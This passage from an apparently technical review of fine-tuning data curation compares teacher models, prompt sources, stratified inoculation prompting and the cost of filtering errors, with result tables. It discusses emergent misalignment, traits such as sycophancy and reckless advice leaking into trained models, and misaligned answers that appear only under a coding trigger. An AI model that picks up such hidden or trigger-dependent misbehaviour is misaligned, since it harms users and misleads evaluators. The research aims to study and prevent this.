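| Teacher for coding questions | QwQ-32B / DeepSeek-R1 / Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 44.2 / 42.3 / 29.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 answered the questions from all 27 sources, so the 17.2-point gap between the best and worst sources came from the choice of prompts. The prompts still affected the student partly through the responses, because a harder or clearer question leads to different reasoning. Guha and colleagues also improved results by keeping only the questions that a model rated hardest or gave the longest answers to.

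More varied questions did not help in these experiments. Two question sources worked better than sixteen, though the researchers added sources in order of quality, so the larger mixtures also contained worse questions. Asking the teacher for several answers to each question was a good substitute for more questions. In science, sixteen answers per question gave an average score of 36.2, compared with 35.0 for one answer, after removing exact duplicates in both cases. At a fixed dataset size, sixteen answers per question requires about a sixteenth as many questions.

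The choice of teacher, the model that generates the responses, mattered a great deal, but the strongest model was not the best teacher. DeepSeek-R1 scores 23 points higher than QwQ-32B on one of the science benchmarks, yet the student trained on its responses was weaker. Filtering the responses brought no worthwhile gain in any of the three subjects, even when GPT checked them.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that low-quality solutions broadly hurt generalization, while verified reasoning consistently improved it across subjects. This can be consistent with the OpenThoughts result, because a good teacher model's wrong answers may still contain useful reasoning, and filtering for correctness may discard answers to the hardest questions, which are often the most useful.

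None of the eight OpenThoughts benchmarks measures a trait such as readiness to blackmail or compliance with harmful requests, so a dataset can score best on all of them and still make the model behave worse. Ren and colleagues found that reasoning improved after SFT while safety got worse. They also found that performance on other subjects first fell and then recovered with longer training, so a developer who compares datasets using short runs might reject a good one.

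The two goals are most likely to conflict in the choice of teacher. If a developer picks the teacher with the best benchmark results, the fine-tuned model also acquires whatever traits that teacher's responses pass on, so developers should test for those traits when comparing teachers.

### Pairing flawed responses with suitable prompts

Filtering removes most of the useful responses when nearly all of them also contain the fault. For this situation, Dymkiewicz and colleagues designed stratified inoculation prompting, which pairs repeated clean examples with varied prompts.

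In one of their six setups, the wanted trait is technical vocabulary and the unwanted trait is reckless financial advice. A user asks where to keep $5,000 of emergency savings. The flawed response recommends leveraged funds and the clean one recommends an insured savings account, both in technical language. The flawed example gets the system prompt "You give reckless financial advice." Clean examples get varied prompts, including plain assistant prompts, unrelated facts about topics such as honey, requests for careful advice, and instructions to reject the reckless prompt.

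Each setup has about 250 distinct clean examples, each appearing about five times. The table compares this method with ordinary inoculation, in which the same clean examples appear once each. Scores run from 0 to 100, and leakage is an average over six kinds of test prompt.

| Wanted / unwanted trait | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, stratified | Wanted trait, ordinary | Wanted trait, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
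| Self-introduction / sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| French / capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 52.9 | 71.2 |
| Stated confidence / poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 67.9 | 81.0 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
| Technical terms / reckless financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
| Conditional advice / dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

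Average leakage fell from 53 to 22, compared with 16 for a model trained entirely on distinct clean examples. The wanted trait became stronger in five setups, though the gains for self-introduction and historical context could be due to chance. Emergent misalignment also fell in all three setups with harmful advice, such as from 28.5% to 12.6% with financial advice.

A matched control used the same examples once each and changed only the prompts on the clean 5%. Average leakage was about 53 with the inoculation prompt on those examples, 43 with a plain assistant prompt, and 35 with varied prompts. Repeating the clean examples as well as varying their prompts lowered it to 22.

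The effect of the prompts differed from case to case. For poetic style, leakage was 20 when every example had the inoculation prompt and 24 when the clean examples had varied prompts, a difference within the margin of error.

The clean examples also have to show the wanted trait. In a variation on the French setup, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced the clean French responses with ordinary English ones. The model then almost never answered in French, although 90% of the training data was still French. It had apparently learned to use both French and capitals only under the inoculation prompt.

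### The unequal cost of filtering errors

The table gives average leakage when Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately sorted some examples wrongly.

| Error rate | Flawed responses treated as clean | Clean responses treated as flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

A 5% error rate in the clean subset means only about 12 flawed examples, repeated to fill about 60 of 5,000 training positions, but they raised leakage by 7 points. At a 50% error rate, leakage was higher than with ordinary inoculation. Each flawed example shows the model producing the fault under a prompt that did not ask for it, which is what the method is supposed to prevent.

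Treating clean responses as flawed even made the inoculation prompt a weaker trigger, because the model sometimes saw good behaviour under it. A developer should therefore accept only the most clearly clean examples and inoculate everything doubtful. A small clean subset can be enough, since repeating 1% of the data as clean examples also greatly reduced leakage. But these labelling errors were random, and a real classifier may keep missing the same subtle form of a fault.

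Discarding the flawed data and training on only the 250 clean examples, about 20 times each, produced less leakage than the stratified method. It kept most of the wanted trait, though slightly less than the stratified method did. But in the financial setup, a validity check rejected 287 of 600 answers from these overtrained models as too garbled or unreliable to score. Keeping the flawed examples is most useful when there are too few clean ones to train a working model.

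### Curation choices

Every choice in the table has experimental support and at least one known failure.

| Choice | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the response | Kutasov and colleagues' final rewrite of advice responses cut misbehaviour from 19% to about 1%. | Rosser and Lee deleted bold type from the training text, and the model used it as often as before. |
| Replace the response instead of dropping the example | Engels and Nanda removed date confusion by replacing responses to date prompts. Dropping those prompts failed. | The new teacher can pass on its own traits or lower the student's ability. |
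| Vary the prompts | Lin and colleagues raised success with new Sokoban commands from 0% to at least 84%. | Variety alone did not help with harder puzzles, and rewording an inoculation prompt can bring the unwanted trait back. |
| Pair flawed responses with prompts that ask for the flaw | Dymkiewicz and colleagues cut average leakage from 53 to 22 by also pairing repeated clean examples with varied prompts. | A dozen flawed examples in the clean subset raised leakage by 7 points, and users can still ask for the flaw. |
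| Test under training-like prompts | Dubiński and colleagues found under 0.4% misaligned answers to plain questions and 22.3% with a coding cue. | The test misses any trigger that the developer does not think to include. |
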